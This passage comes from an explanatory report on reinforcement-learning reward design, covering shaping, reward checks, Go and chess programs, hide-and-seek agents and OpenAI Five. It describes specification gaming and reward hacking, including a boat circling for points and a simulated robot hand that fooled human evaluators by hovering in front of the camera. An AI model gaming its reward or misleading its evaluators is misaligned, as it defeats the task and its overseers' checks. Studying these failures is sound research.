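
sensor reward = deliveries + penalised events

Osei points out that this depends on the task's simple design. The designer also has to know every loophole in advance, which Osei did, having built them in. Some of the reported results are also inconsistent. The second robot had one penalised event and no covering, so it must have ended the episode holding dirt, but Osei says its policy abandoned no dirt. For the first robot, covering two pieces should have raised the count from 20 to 22, not 23. The study clearly demonstrates the fault but is weak evidence for the remedy.

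### Checking the rewards before training

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward function. They consider failing any of the first four a definite problem and failing the others a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of doing the task, with no argument that this leaves the best behaviour unchanged |
| Ranking of episodes | An episode that people agree is worse has a higher return |
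| Tolerance of risk | The return favours gambles that people would refuse |
| Loopholes | The trained agent's bad behaviour raises its return |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about has no effect on the reward |
| Overlapping terms | Two parts of the reward measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until one agent behaved well |
| Incomplete description | The write-up omits the reward, the discount factor, the end conditions or the length of a step |

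In the ranking check, the designer imagines two complete episodes, adds up the rewards in each, and checks whether the higher total goes to the episode people would prefer. Most people can easily say which of two car journeys was better, even if they can't put a number on either. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays safely parked. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and could calculate both totals for nine of the reward functions. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total.

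Knox's slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show how step rewards can outweigh the penalty for a crash. In one example, a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress, then loses 1 for crashing, for a total of 3, while a parked car earns 0. One published reward function in the slides subtracts 10 for a collision and adds (v − 40)/40 on each step, where v is the speed in kilometres per hour. At 60 kilometres per hour, a car earns 0.5 per step, so 20 steps of driving make up for a crash.

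A reward function can rank episodes correctly and still make risky driving worthwhile. In another example from the slides, a completed trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten still averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked. It breaks even at one crash in six trips. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for nine published reward functions and converted it into kilometres per collision. Under all nine, a car that crashed as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 would still score higher by driving than by staying parked. Even under the strictest, this would hold at 2,000 times their rough estimate of that driver's crash rate. One of the nine came from a racing video game, to which real-world safety standards do not apply.

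Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic collision penalty can teach an unskilled agent never to leave its parking space. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

Knox and colleagues also found step rewards in 13 of the 19 papers, for behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These rules of thumb sometimes reward bad driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. They examined eight of the 13 papers closely, and none separated the step rewards from the true reward or discussed whether the step rewards were safe. Only one mentioned a harmful effect: the racing cars failed to take the best line, partly because they always tried to stay in the centre of the track.

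### Rewards designed by trial and error

Many designers instead look for faults by training an agent, watching what it does, adjusting the rewards and training it again. All eight groups of driving researchers who described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. In a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, reported in Knox's slides, 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

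The method does catch obvious failures. Knox and colleagues found no cars driving in endless circles in the papers they reviewed, and they suspect that the designers had already seen and removed such loops. But a reward function that works well with the learning algorithm and settings used for testing can do worse than other reward functions when these change. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, confirmed in computational experiments that designers can overfit a reward function in this way. They also found evidence of the problem when they observed experts designing rewards in a controlled study. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the test agents, which could give it time to find loopholes that the tests missed.

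Booth and colleagues also found that experts typically judged how good each action was in each state, one at a time. But a learning program maximises the total reward over the episode, and rewards that look sensible individually can add up to the wrong task. Knox's slides give the example of a grid where the agent should reach a goal as quickly as possible. A designer might give 1 for every move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. The total is then the number of moves towards the goal, and an agent can increase it by repeatedly stepping away from the goal and back towards it, without ever arriving. A reward of −1 for every move until the goal makes the total equal to minus the travel time, so the agent maximises it by arriving as quickly as possible.

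Knox and colleagues still accept some trial and error. Designers may tune step rewards freely if they keep them separate from the true reward, because step rewards only help the agent learn. They may also change the true reward when they have learned something about what they want by watching an agent behave.

### Limiting step rewards and tracking the outcome

A designer who does not want to write a potential function can instead reward each milestone only the first time the agent reaches it in an episode, which limits the total reward the agent can collect from milestones. In the earlier three-state task, with a bonus of 3 for first entering B, an agent that shuttles between A and B gets a return of 3, while one that finishes gets 12. The agent's state must record which milestones it has reached, because the reward for a move now depends on this history.

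A single bonus can still cause a detour. Suppose the agent can reach a milestone in one step from A, but visiting it delays reaching the goal by two steps. The visit reduces the value of the goal from 9 to 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, so any bonus above 1.71 makes the detour optimal.

Potentials can reward milestones without this side effect. Klassen describes a grid where the agent has to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential is

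Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

where n is the number of flags collected and t an estimate of the steps needed to go straight to the goal from the start. If t is 50, the potential is −45 at the start and rises by 10 with each flag. Touching the same flag again changes nothing. At the goal, the designer sets the potential to zero.

Designers can also fade step rewards out during training. Once a bonus reaches zero, only the true reward remains, so the policies that are optimal for the task are optimal again. The agent may still fail to find one of them. An agent that has spent its training riding a bicycle in circles may never have reached the goal, so when the bonus disappears it has no experience of anything better. Fading works best when the step rewards have already led the agent to the outcome reward at least some of the time.

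None of these measures shows whether the agent is doing the task. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward separately and reporting the true return alongside the shaped one. If the shaped return rises while the true return stays flat, the agent is probably collecting step rewards without doing the task. In Osei's training records, for example, the number of deliveries stayed near zero throughout the 500 episodes, while the final policy's sensor score was close to the maximum. The designer can record the outcome even if the agent never receives it as a reward.

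### The checks applied to the boat race

A designer who knew that the targets reappear could have found the fault in *CoastRunners* before any training, even without knowing about the lagoon. The ranking check would compare an episode in which a boat completes the course with one in which it stays wherever targets are easiest to hit. People would prefer the completed race. But suppose the course has 30 targets worth one point each. A boat that keeps circling through the same three passes 30 points on its eleventh circuit, so with enough time the worse episode gets the higher score.

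A reward for finishing helps only if it is worth more than the points the boat could collect by circling until the episode ends. If each target counts only once, the boat can earn at most three points in the lagoon, so a much smaller reward for finishing is enough.

Counting finished races separately during training would have exposed the problem, even as the score rose above the human average. The designer could then apply the loophole check by taking a recorded episode, replacing the circling with an ordinary run to the finish, changing as little else as possible, and comparing the scores. The original episode scores higher, which confirms that the reward encourages circling. OpenAI suggested that even a small amount of human feedback on the agent's episodes might have prevented this behaviour.

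The ranking check would have helped less with the Lego brick, because the designer would have had to think of an upside-down brick, and anyone who had thought of it would probably have measured the height from a different point. The loophole check doesn't require that foresight, because it starts from what the agent has done, and the designer can see the flipped brick immediately in a recording of the arm.

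## When do step rewards rule out a strategy the designer did not foresee?

Step rewards can rule out an unforeseen strategy by making it worth less to the agent than the strategy the designer had in mind, or by leading the agent toward other behavior so that it never tries the unforeseen strategy. Whether this happens depends on the kind of strategy and on how the designer combines the step rewards with the outcome reward.

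### Three kinds of unforeseen strategy

In DoorKey, a small grid world that researchers use to test learning agents, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal on the far side of a wall. Designers often give one-time bonuses for such steps. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, mention 0.2 for picking up a key as a typical example. An agent could surprise the designer of this task in three ways:

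- It could find a new way to achieve a rewarded step, such as an unexpected path to the key.
- It could find a bypass, a route to the goal that skips rewarded steps. If the wall had a gap that the designer had overlooked, the agent could walk through it without the key.
- It could collect reward without reaching the goal, which is specification gaming. If every pick-up earned the bonus, the agent could keep dropping the key and picking it up again.

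Step rewards don't discourage a new path to the key, because the agent gets the same bonus whichever path it takes. But they are often the cause of specification gaming. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a small version of *Pac-Man*, where the player must eat every food pellet before a ghost catches it. With rewards of 10 for winning, −10 for losing and 1 for each pellet, the agent won 98.4 per cent of games after 2,500 training episodes. When they added a reward of 1 for every move it survived, it won 12.9 per cent. It concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating the pellets, and the ghost eventually caught it.

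A bypass achieves what the designer wanted, but the agent has to give up bonuses to use it.

### Bonuses on top of an outcome reward

Suppose the designer knows a route that passes three milestones and ends with an outcome reward of 10. A bypass that nobody has thought of passes no milestones and ends with 12. Without discounting, the totals under different reward schemes are:

| Rewards | Known route | Bypass |
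|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 10 | 12 |
| Outcome reward plus 0.5 per milestone | 11.5 | 12 |
| Outcome reward plus 1 per milestone | 13 | 12 |
| Outcome reward plus potential-based step rewards | 10 | 12 |
| 1 per milestone and no outcome reward | 3 | 0 |

With a bonus of b per milestone, the bypass earns more total reward only if 12 is more than 10 + 3b, so b must be below 2/3. In general, a bypass earns more only if its extra outcome reward exceeds the bonuses it misses. Wang and colleagues likewise note that even one-time bonuses can change which route the agent prefers.

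A designer can't calculate this limit for a route nobody knows about, but can cap the loss of outcome reward. If the bonuses in one episode never add up to more than B, a route that skips every milestone still earns more in total than any route whose outcome reward is more than B lower. The agent's best policy therefore gives up at most B of outcome reward. With three bonuses of 1, it could lose at most 3, and in this example it loses 2.

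Many outcome rewards depend only on success or failure. If both routes earned 10, any bonus that the bypass missed would put it behind, unless discounting favoured it for being quicker. Discounting may help only a little, as with the lock that has a second, shorter combination. With a discount factor of 0.9, opening the lock in 12 choices is worth 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31, and opening it in 20 is worth about 0.14. Suppose a wrong choice no longer ends the attempt, each right choice on the long route earns a bonus, and the short route earns none. A bonus of just over 0.02 per choice then makes the long route better.

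Zhai and colleagues found a similar trade-off in tasks without randomness where the agent can reach each milestone only once per episode. They counted sweeps of value iteration, each of which updates the value estimate of every state. On one four-by-four grid, finding a policy that reached the goal took eight sweeps with only the outcome reward and three with milestone rewards, because the estimates only had to spread from one milestone to the next. The resulting policy still takes the shortest path if every route has to pass the same milestones in the same order, but it may take a longer one if different routes pass different milestones. Using only the outcome reward would produce the shortest path but take more computation. The trade-off also appeared when they trained agents with Q-learning and with neural networks.

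The safest steps to reward are therefore those that every successful route must include. Nobody can win *Pac-Man* without eating all the pellets, so no winning strategy misses out on a bonus for eating them. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, raising the bonus from 1 to 10 increased the share of games won after 500 episodes from 33.0 to 57.8 per cent, but after 2,500 episodes the agent won about 98 per cent with either bonus. With no bonus for pellets, it won 0.6 per cent of games after 1,000 episodes and 96.0 per cent after 2,500.

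In other tasks the agent rarely succeeds without step rewards. On an eight-by-eight version of DoorKey, Wang and colleagues' agents succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time with only the outcome reward, and 97.6 per cent of the time with step rewards that a language model wrote and then revised after short training runs. An agent that almost never reaches the goal is unlikely to discover a better way of reaching it, so leaving out step rewards does not by itself enable the agent to find a strategy the designer did not foresee.

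### A better route that the agent never tries

Potential-based step rewards preserve the ranking of policies, so the bypass still beats the known route by 12 to 10, but the agent has to find it. Suppose the starting state has a potential of 0, the milestones have potentials of 1, 2 and 3, and the designer mistakes the bypass for a dead end and gives its states a potential of −5. The known route then earns 1 at each milestone and 10 − 3 = 7 at the goal. The bypass takes five moves, of which the first earns −5, the next three earn 0, and the last earns 12 + 5 = 17.

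Müller and Kudenko give a condition for the first visit to raise the estimate for an action. The reward for the move, including the step reward, has to be larger than

(1 − γ)Q₀

where Q₀ is the starting estimate for every action. Without discounting, this threshold is zero. The agent's estimate for moving to the first milestone therefore rises, and its estimate for entering the bypass falls. The low potentials work like pessimistic starting estimates. As the agent learns the known route, its estimate for that route climbs towards 10, and it enters the bypass again only when it explores at random.

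If the current policy makes each of the five moves 1 per cent of the time, the agent completes the bypass about once in ten billion (100⁵) tries. At a thousand tries a second, that would take nearly four months. If it made each move 10 per cent of the time, it would need only 100,000 tries. As with the lock, rewarding each correct move would cut the ten billion tries to about 500, but the designer can't reward the moves of a route nobody has thought of.

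Common exploration rules produce probabilities of this size. Under the ε-greedy rule, an agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with probability ε it picks an action at random. With four actions and ε at 0.04, it takes each of the other three actions 1 per cent of the time. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) analyses this rule on a grid where the agent has 13 moves, just enough to reach the goal without a detour. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and, in two versions of the task, also earns 1/26 the first time it reaches each of several "breadcrumbs".

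The breadcrumbs, which are ordinary one-time bonuses, make learning much faster when they lie along the shortest path. If they lead to a far corner instead, the agent learns to follow them and gets stuck there, and the number of episodes it needs to find the goal grows exponentially with the length of the route. Going straight to the goal is the optimal policy in both versions, so even bonuses too small to change the best route can keep an agent from finding it.

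Dann and colleagues also show that potential-based shaping does not change how efficiently the ε-greedy rule itself explores, because every policy keeps the same return. They attribute the practical benefits of shaping to optimistic or pessimistic starting estimates. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) interprets this result to mean that learning speed depends on how optimistic the starting estimates are compared with the potentials.

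A designer can use this to avoid ruling out unforeseen routes, by giving high potentials to states whose value is unknown. With a potential of 15 on the bypass, for example, the agent would keep trying the moves there until it had learned their actual value. According to Wiewiora, an agent with optimistic starting values in a task without randomness finds a goal in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. But the agent also has to investigate every real dead end with a high potential.

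A correct ranking does not prevent specification gaming either. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which agents earned reward by satisfying artificial needs. The agents could also take an easy action that reset the needs. They learned to use it and stopped solving the task, even though solving the task would have earned the most reward.

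### Faster learning by leaving states out

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) analysed how step rewards speed up learning. Even the best general-purpose exploration methods may have to visit every state at least once. Good shaping lets an agent skip some of them. For example, an agent that starts in the middle of a maze can leave half of it unexplored if the shaping points it towards the side with the goal.

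In their version of shaping, the designer supplies an estimate Ṽ of the value of each state under the optimal policy, V\*, and a factor β that allows for the estimate being too low. The two have to satisfy

V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state s

The agent receives exploration bonuses for actions it has rarely tried, and these bonuses are larger where Ṽ is larger. It also caps its own estimate of each state's value at βṼ. If an action looks worse than the best available one even when the next state is valued at this cap, the agent soon stops taking it. The agent then no longer explores states that it can reach only through such actions.

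Gupta and colleagues measured how much less total reward an agent earns while learning than one that follows the optimal policy from the start. They proved that, over a long run, the main part of this loss depends on the number of states left in the search, not on the size of the whole task. In their simulations, the method helped most in a corridor where the agent started in the middle and one side held many useless states. It helped less in a corridor that led only one way, because there were few states to leave out.

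If the inequality holds in every state, the agent loses nothing by skipping these states, because none of them lies on an optimal route. But the inequality is likely to fail on a route the designer did not foresee. Suppose β is 1.5 and the designer values the states on the bypass at 4. Their upper limit is then 6, so the agent settles on the known route, which is worth 10. Even if the agent had completed the bypass while exploring and earned 12, the limit would hold its estimate of the bypass at 6, and it would go back to the known route. With fixed potentials, enough experience eventually corrects the agent's estimates.

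A β of 3 would raise the limit for the bypass to 12, enough to keep it from dropping out. But it would also double the limit for every other state, so fewer useless states would drop out. If the designer had valued the bypass at 0, no β would help. Gupta and colleagues suggest running versions of the program with several values of β and favouring those with higher returns. This worked about as well as knowing the right β, but performance fell when the shaping was less accurate and needed a larger β.

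In their simulations, the designer's estimates were the true optimal values multiplied by random factors within the range that β allowed. Every good route therefore kept a reasonable estimate, so the simulations do not test a designer who has overlooked a route. Even so, inaccurate estimates slowed learning considerably in corridors with only a few paths to the goal. On an open grid with many paths, the estimates had little effect until they were very inaccurate.

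### Rewards for steps alone

A designer can also drop the outcome reward and reward the agent only for steps. In the example, the known route then earns 3 and the bypass earns nothing. The known route would still earn more if the bonuses were smaller, or if the bypass led to an outcome worth 1,000 instead of 12, because the agent no longer receives any reward for the outcome.

A judge who grades each move can be less restrictive than a list of milestones. If the judge gives 0.5 for each of the bypass's five moves, the bypass earns 2.5, less than the known route's 3. At 0.7 per move, it earns 3.5, which is more than the known route. Some unforeseen strategies will therefore pass, but step rewards alone still rule out those the judge rates too low. MONA, a training method that bases each step's reward partly on how useful an overseer expects the step to be later, relies on this restriction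 for safety.

Step rewards most disadvantage strategies whose value shows only at the end. If the first four moves of the bypass look pointless, the judge gives them no reward, so nothing leads the agent to continue to the fifth. After seeing the complete route, the judge could learn to score the early moves higher next time, but someone or something would have to produce that route first.

### How much freedom milestones leave

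A step reward specifies what the agent should reach, but not how to get there. When Popov and colleagues rewarded their robot arm for lifting the brick, they did not prescribe the movements. Step rewards are therefore often less restrictive than the examples so far suggest, because those examples treat the known route as one fixed sequence of moves.

An agent's freedom to choose its own strategy depends on how closely the designer spaces the rewards. For example, an agent might have to move 8 squares right and 8 squares up, in any order. The designer could place milestones at equal intervals along the diagonal, or reward every square along one route.

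| Rewarded squares before the goal | Shortest routes that collect every reward |
|---|---|
| None | 12,870 |
| 1 milestone | 4,900 |
| 3 milestones | 1,296 |
| 7 milestones | 256 |
| All 15 squares along one route | 1 |

All these routes are equally long, so the table measures how much choice of route the agent has, not its chance of finding a better one. With three milestones, more than a thousand routes still earn every bonus, but a route around the edge of the grid earns none.

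Learning gets harder as step rewards are spaced further apart. In Dann and colleagues' analysis of helpful step rewards, the difficulty depends on the distance from one reward to the next rather than the distance to the goal. If the agent makes each necessary move 1 per cent of the time, it reaches a reward two moves away once in 10,000 tries on average, and one four moves away once in 100 million.

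Milestones can even help an agent find a bypass, if the bypass shares some of them. Suppose the bypass leaves the known route after the second milestone. The agent then misses only one bonus, so the bypass earns 12 + 2b and the known route earns 10 + 3b. The bypass earns more if b is below 2. If two unusual moves remain from that point, an agent that reliably reaches the second milestone makes both of them once in 10,000 tries. Without step rewards, the agent might never reach that milestone. Step rewards therefore most strongly discourage bypasses that leave the known route early.

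### Welcome and unwelcome surprises

Designers want to keep useful bypasses and prevent specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped Lego brick at one end and Move 37, a surprising move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo, at the other. They write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised researchers, likewise argues that the same optimisation process drives both breakthroughs and exploits.

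This is true of the learning program, which receives only rewards, and those don't distinguish a clever route from a loophole with the same return. The designer, however, can separate the two ends of the spectrum fairly easily by checking whether the agent reached the goal, using a record kept apart from the reward. The rules of Go determined who won the game in which AlphaGo played Move 37. Anyone who looked at the flipped Lego brick could see that it was not on top of the other one. In DoorKey, an agent that walks through a gap reaches the goal, unlike one that keeps picking up the key.

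The check depends on what the designer wants, so the same behaviour can count as a success or a failure. Krakovna and colleagues note that when researchers use Atari games to test learning algorithms, it does not matter whether the agent exploits a loophole, and finding one is a good sign. A designer who wanted the boat in *CoastRunners* to race would call the same discovery a fault. Other people can still apply the check once the designer has stated the purpose clearly.

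It is harder to decide whether an unforeseen strategy should be ruled out when the designer has not stated everything they want. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. It succeeded as measured by distance, but it exploited a fault in the simulator, so the method would be useless for a real robot. Similarly, a designer who wants the quickest way to the goal would welcome a gap in the DoorKey wall, while one who wants to study how agents learn to use keys would close it.

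The agent's behaviour can also mislead the people checking it. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, human evaluators judged whether a simulated robot hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. A record of the outcome is useful only if it measures the outcome itself, and these evaluators could judge only how the grasp looked from one camera.

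Step rewards are the same whether the bypass is a better route or a fault in the simulator, so the designer has to determine which it is. With a bonus of 1 per milestone, the bypass loses by 13 to 12 in both cases.

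## Which unforeseen strategies have agents found, and what were they rewarded for?

Agents have surprised experts both when rewarded only for results and when also rewarded for intermediate steps. AlphaGo, a Go program rewarded only for winning, played a move that observers first took for a mistake. OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the video game *Dota 2*, was rewarded for winning and for twenty other kinds of event, and still played in ways that nobody had prescribed.

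### Move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. In March 2016 AlphaGo, developed by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that Go has a single reward, which comes at the end of the game and depends on whether the player won or lost. AlphaGo received no reward along the way for surrounding territory or capturing stones.

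Google DeepMind first gave AlphaGo thousands of expert games to learn how humans play, then had it play against different versions of itself. One neural network chose moves, and another, the value network, predicted the winner from the position on the board. These predictions showed in the middle of a game whether a position was promising, which is the kind of guidance designers often supply with step rewards. The value network learned to make them from the results of games, so nobody had to decide in advance which positions counted as progress.

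The best-known move of the match was the 37th of the second game. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to limit the area that stone can control. Shoulder hits are common in Go, but not in that position at that stage of the game. According to Dean, almost all the commentators said that no human would play it, and AlphaGo's engineers put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and went on to lose.

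Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating on the match, called the move creative and unique. In an essay ten years later, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, chose it as the defining moment of the match. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘알파고 아버지’가 꼽은 전설의 수 ‘37수’*, a Korean newspaper report on the essay, reports that people first thought the move was a mistake and later recognised that it had decided the game. Another professional, An Younggil, was more cautious at the time. He praised Lee's reply as exquisite and thought that control of the game had shifted several times afterwards. Experts agree that the move was good and surprising, but the claim that it decided the game comes mainly from the developer's side.

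The figure of 1 in 10,000 is AlphaGo's estimate of how unusual the move was, not a count of human games. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech retrospective, reports the same estimate for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which he won, so people can find moves this improbable too.

On a Google Arts & Culture page, the professional player Fan Hui, who advised AlphaGo's developers after losing to an earlier version, attributes Move 37 to the program's freedom from the tradition and teaching of human play. His explanation doesn't quite fit the version that played Lee, which had started by imitating human experts. That version had learned how unlikely a human was to play the move, but also that the move was worth playing. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that it must have learned that the move was worth playing from games against itself, and that another training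 run might never have explored such moves.

The choice of reward also explains some of AlphaGo's less famous surprises. Its developers said that it maximised its chance of winning, whatever the margin. It would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by 1½ points over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20. Suppose they had rewarded it for points instead, and that any loss would have been by 20 points. The first option would then average

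0.99 × 1.5 − 0.01 × 20 ≈ 1.3 points

and the second 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12, so the program would have gambled. During the match, some of AlphaGo's safe moves looked weak to professionals. Commentators thought that its move 167 in the second game was a blatant mistake that gave Lee a chance, but An suggested that it was better understood as a declaration of victory.

### Learning without human games

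AlphaGo Zero, a later version, received the same kind of reward but had no human games to imitate. SMARTmania reports that it beat an older version 100–0 after three days of training. Human examples were therefore unnecessary for playing at that level. They may even have held the older program back, but this result can't confirm that, because DeepMind also changed the training method, using search during training to produce better games for AlphaGo Zero to learn from.

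An outcome reward works in Go partly because of self-play, in which a program plays a copy of itself. A game lasts about 150 moves, but one side wins however badly both play, so even the first games give the program something to learn from, unlike failed attempts at the twenty-choice lock. The reward also stays informative as the program improves, because its opponent improves too.

Go programs still play far better than people. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat the program KataGo 2–1, but he had a two-stone handicap in his favour. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes him as saying that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible.

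### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

DeepMind extended AlphaGo Zero to chess and other games as AlphaZero, which also learned by playing against itself and was rewarded only for the result. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether top players could learn the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves.

The researchers searched the activity inside AlphaZero's neural network for patterns, which they called concepts, that accompanied particular plans. They kept a concept only if it contained information missing from human games and another program could learn it from examples. For each concept, they picked chess positions in which AlphaZero's choice of move depended on it. Four grandmasters first tried a set of these puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A move counted as correct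 if AlphaZero had chosen it.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Based on the percentages Schut and colleagues report, the four grandmasters together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. All four improved, although the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. No comparison group practised without the solutions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also discarded concepts that another program could not learn, which removed those that people were least likely to learn. The study is therefore evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, but it doesn't show what share of them.

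In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, the weakness allowed White to sacrifice the queen for a knight and a bishop and continue developing its pieces. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained why the provoked pawn was a weakness. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

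A designer who rewarded each move by conventional piece values would have discouraged that sacrifice. A queen usually counts as 9 points and a knight or bishop as 3, so giving up a queen for two of them loses 9 − 6 = 3 points. If winning earned only 1 point and all other exchanges were even, a win after the sacrifice would total −2, less than a draw with equal pieces. A potential-based reward would return the 3 points at the end of the game, when the potential goes to zero.

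The lessons did not always work. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but not in a puzzle on the same concept afterwards. Others mentioned the right move in their comments but chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas usually apply in which positions, while AlphaZero combines the same ideas more freely. One grandmaster described a plan to advance the pawns in front of White's own king as "not natural". People may therefore understand an unfamiliar strategy once they see how it continues, even if they would have rejected its first move.

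### Hide-and-seek

Agents can also keep finding new strategies when their opponents keep changing the task. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and fixed walls. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96.

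After that preparation phase, every hider earned 1 on each step when all the hiders were out of sight, and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Any agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square received −10. Agents earned rewards throughout the game, so this was not strictly an outcome reward. Apart from the penalty for leaving, the rewards depended only on the object of the game, which was whether the hiders were hidden. Agents earned nothing for touching a box, building a shelter or using a ramp.

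The teams developed six strategies in turn:

1. Hiders ran away and seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them to make shelters.
3. After another 75 million, seekers moved ramps up to the shelters and jumped in.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders took the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there before the seekers could move.
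5. After 380 million games in total, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto it and rode it to the shelter.
6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. The fifth worked because agents could push themselves along even when they were not on the ground, so an agent standing on a box could move it by holding on to it. Seekers who did this found the hiders, which was the goal of the game, but a robot could not rely on this strategy in the real world.

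Each strategy made the opponents' old one less useful, which gave them a reason to find another. Baker and colleagues contrast this with training a single agent on a fixed task, which leaves it little to learn once it has solved the task. But competition was not enough by itself. Fewer strategies appeared when the games varied less, and two versions that learned from smaller batches of data never settled on good play.

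A designer of step rewards might have rewarded the hiders for keeping their distance from the seekers. This would have helped them learn to run away, which they learned first anyway, but a hider that stayed still in a locked shelter with a seeker just outside would have received less reward. Baker and colleagues instead gave both hiders the same reward as long as no seeker could see them.

### OpenAI Five and its twenty step rewards

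In *Dota 2*, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building called the ancient in the other team's base. Each player controls a hero, a character that grows stronger by gaining experience and buying items with gold. The AI system OpenAI Five chose an action roughly 20,000 times in a game of about 45 minutes. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 public games, although opponents had abandoned 3,140 of the games it won.

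Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the agent's rewards. Team rewards went to all five heroes and individual rewards to the hero responsible.

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Own hero dies | −1 | Individual |
| The unit that delivers the team's items dies | −2 | Team |
| Experience gained, per point | 0.002 | Individual |
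| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | Individual |
| Gold spent without using the delivery unit, per unit | 0.0006 | Individual |
| Change in health, as a fraction of the maximum | 2 | Individual |
| Change in mana, the energy for spells, as a fraction of the maximum | 0.75 | Individual |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Individual |
| Landing the blow that kills a computer-controlled unit | −0.16 | Individual |
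| Killing a unit of one's own side to deny the enemy the reward | 0.15 | Individual |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 | Team |
| Change in the ancient's health, as a fraction of the maximum | 5 | Team |
| Unlocking the strongest computer-controlled units | 4 | Team |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a second-tier tower | 3 | Team |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | 4.5 | Team |
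| Destroying a fourth-tier tower | 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Being in the wrong lane, per second | −0.15 | Individual |

Killing an enemy hero also brings a lot of gold and experience, so the negative reward for the kill only reduces the total. OpenAI's team wrote the list of rewards at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game and made only minor changes later. Some of the rewards resemble potentials. For example, a hero loses reward when its health falls and gains it back when its health recovers. The reward for gold is different, because a hero keeps it even after spending or losing the gold. Berner and colleagues say that they loosely modelled the rewards on potential-based shaping but that its guarantees do not apply.

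To make the rewards zero-sum, the designers subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's own. For example, if a hero gains 100 gold, it earns a reward of 0.6 and each enemy loses 0.12. Two teams that peacefully collect gold at the same rate therefore earn no net reward for it. One team could still collect rewards for intermediate steps against a weaker opponent without finishing the game.

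They also shared rewards within each team. A setting called team spirit, written τ, determined how much of its own reward a hero kept:

final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

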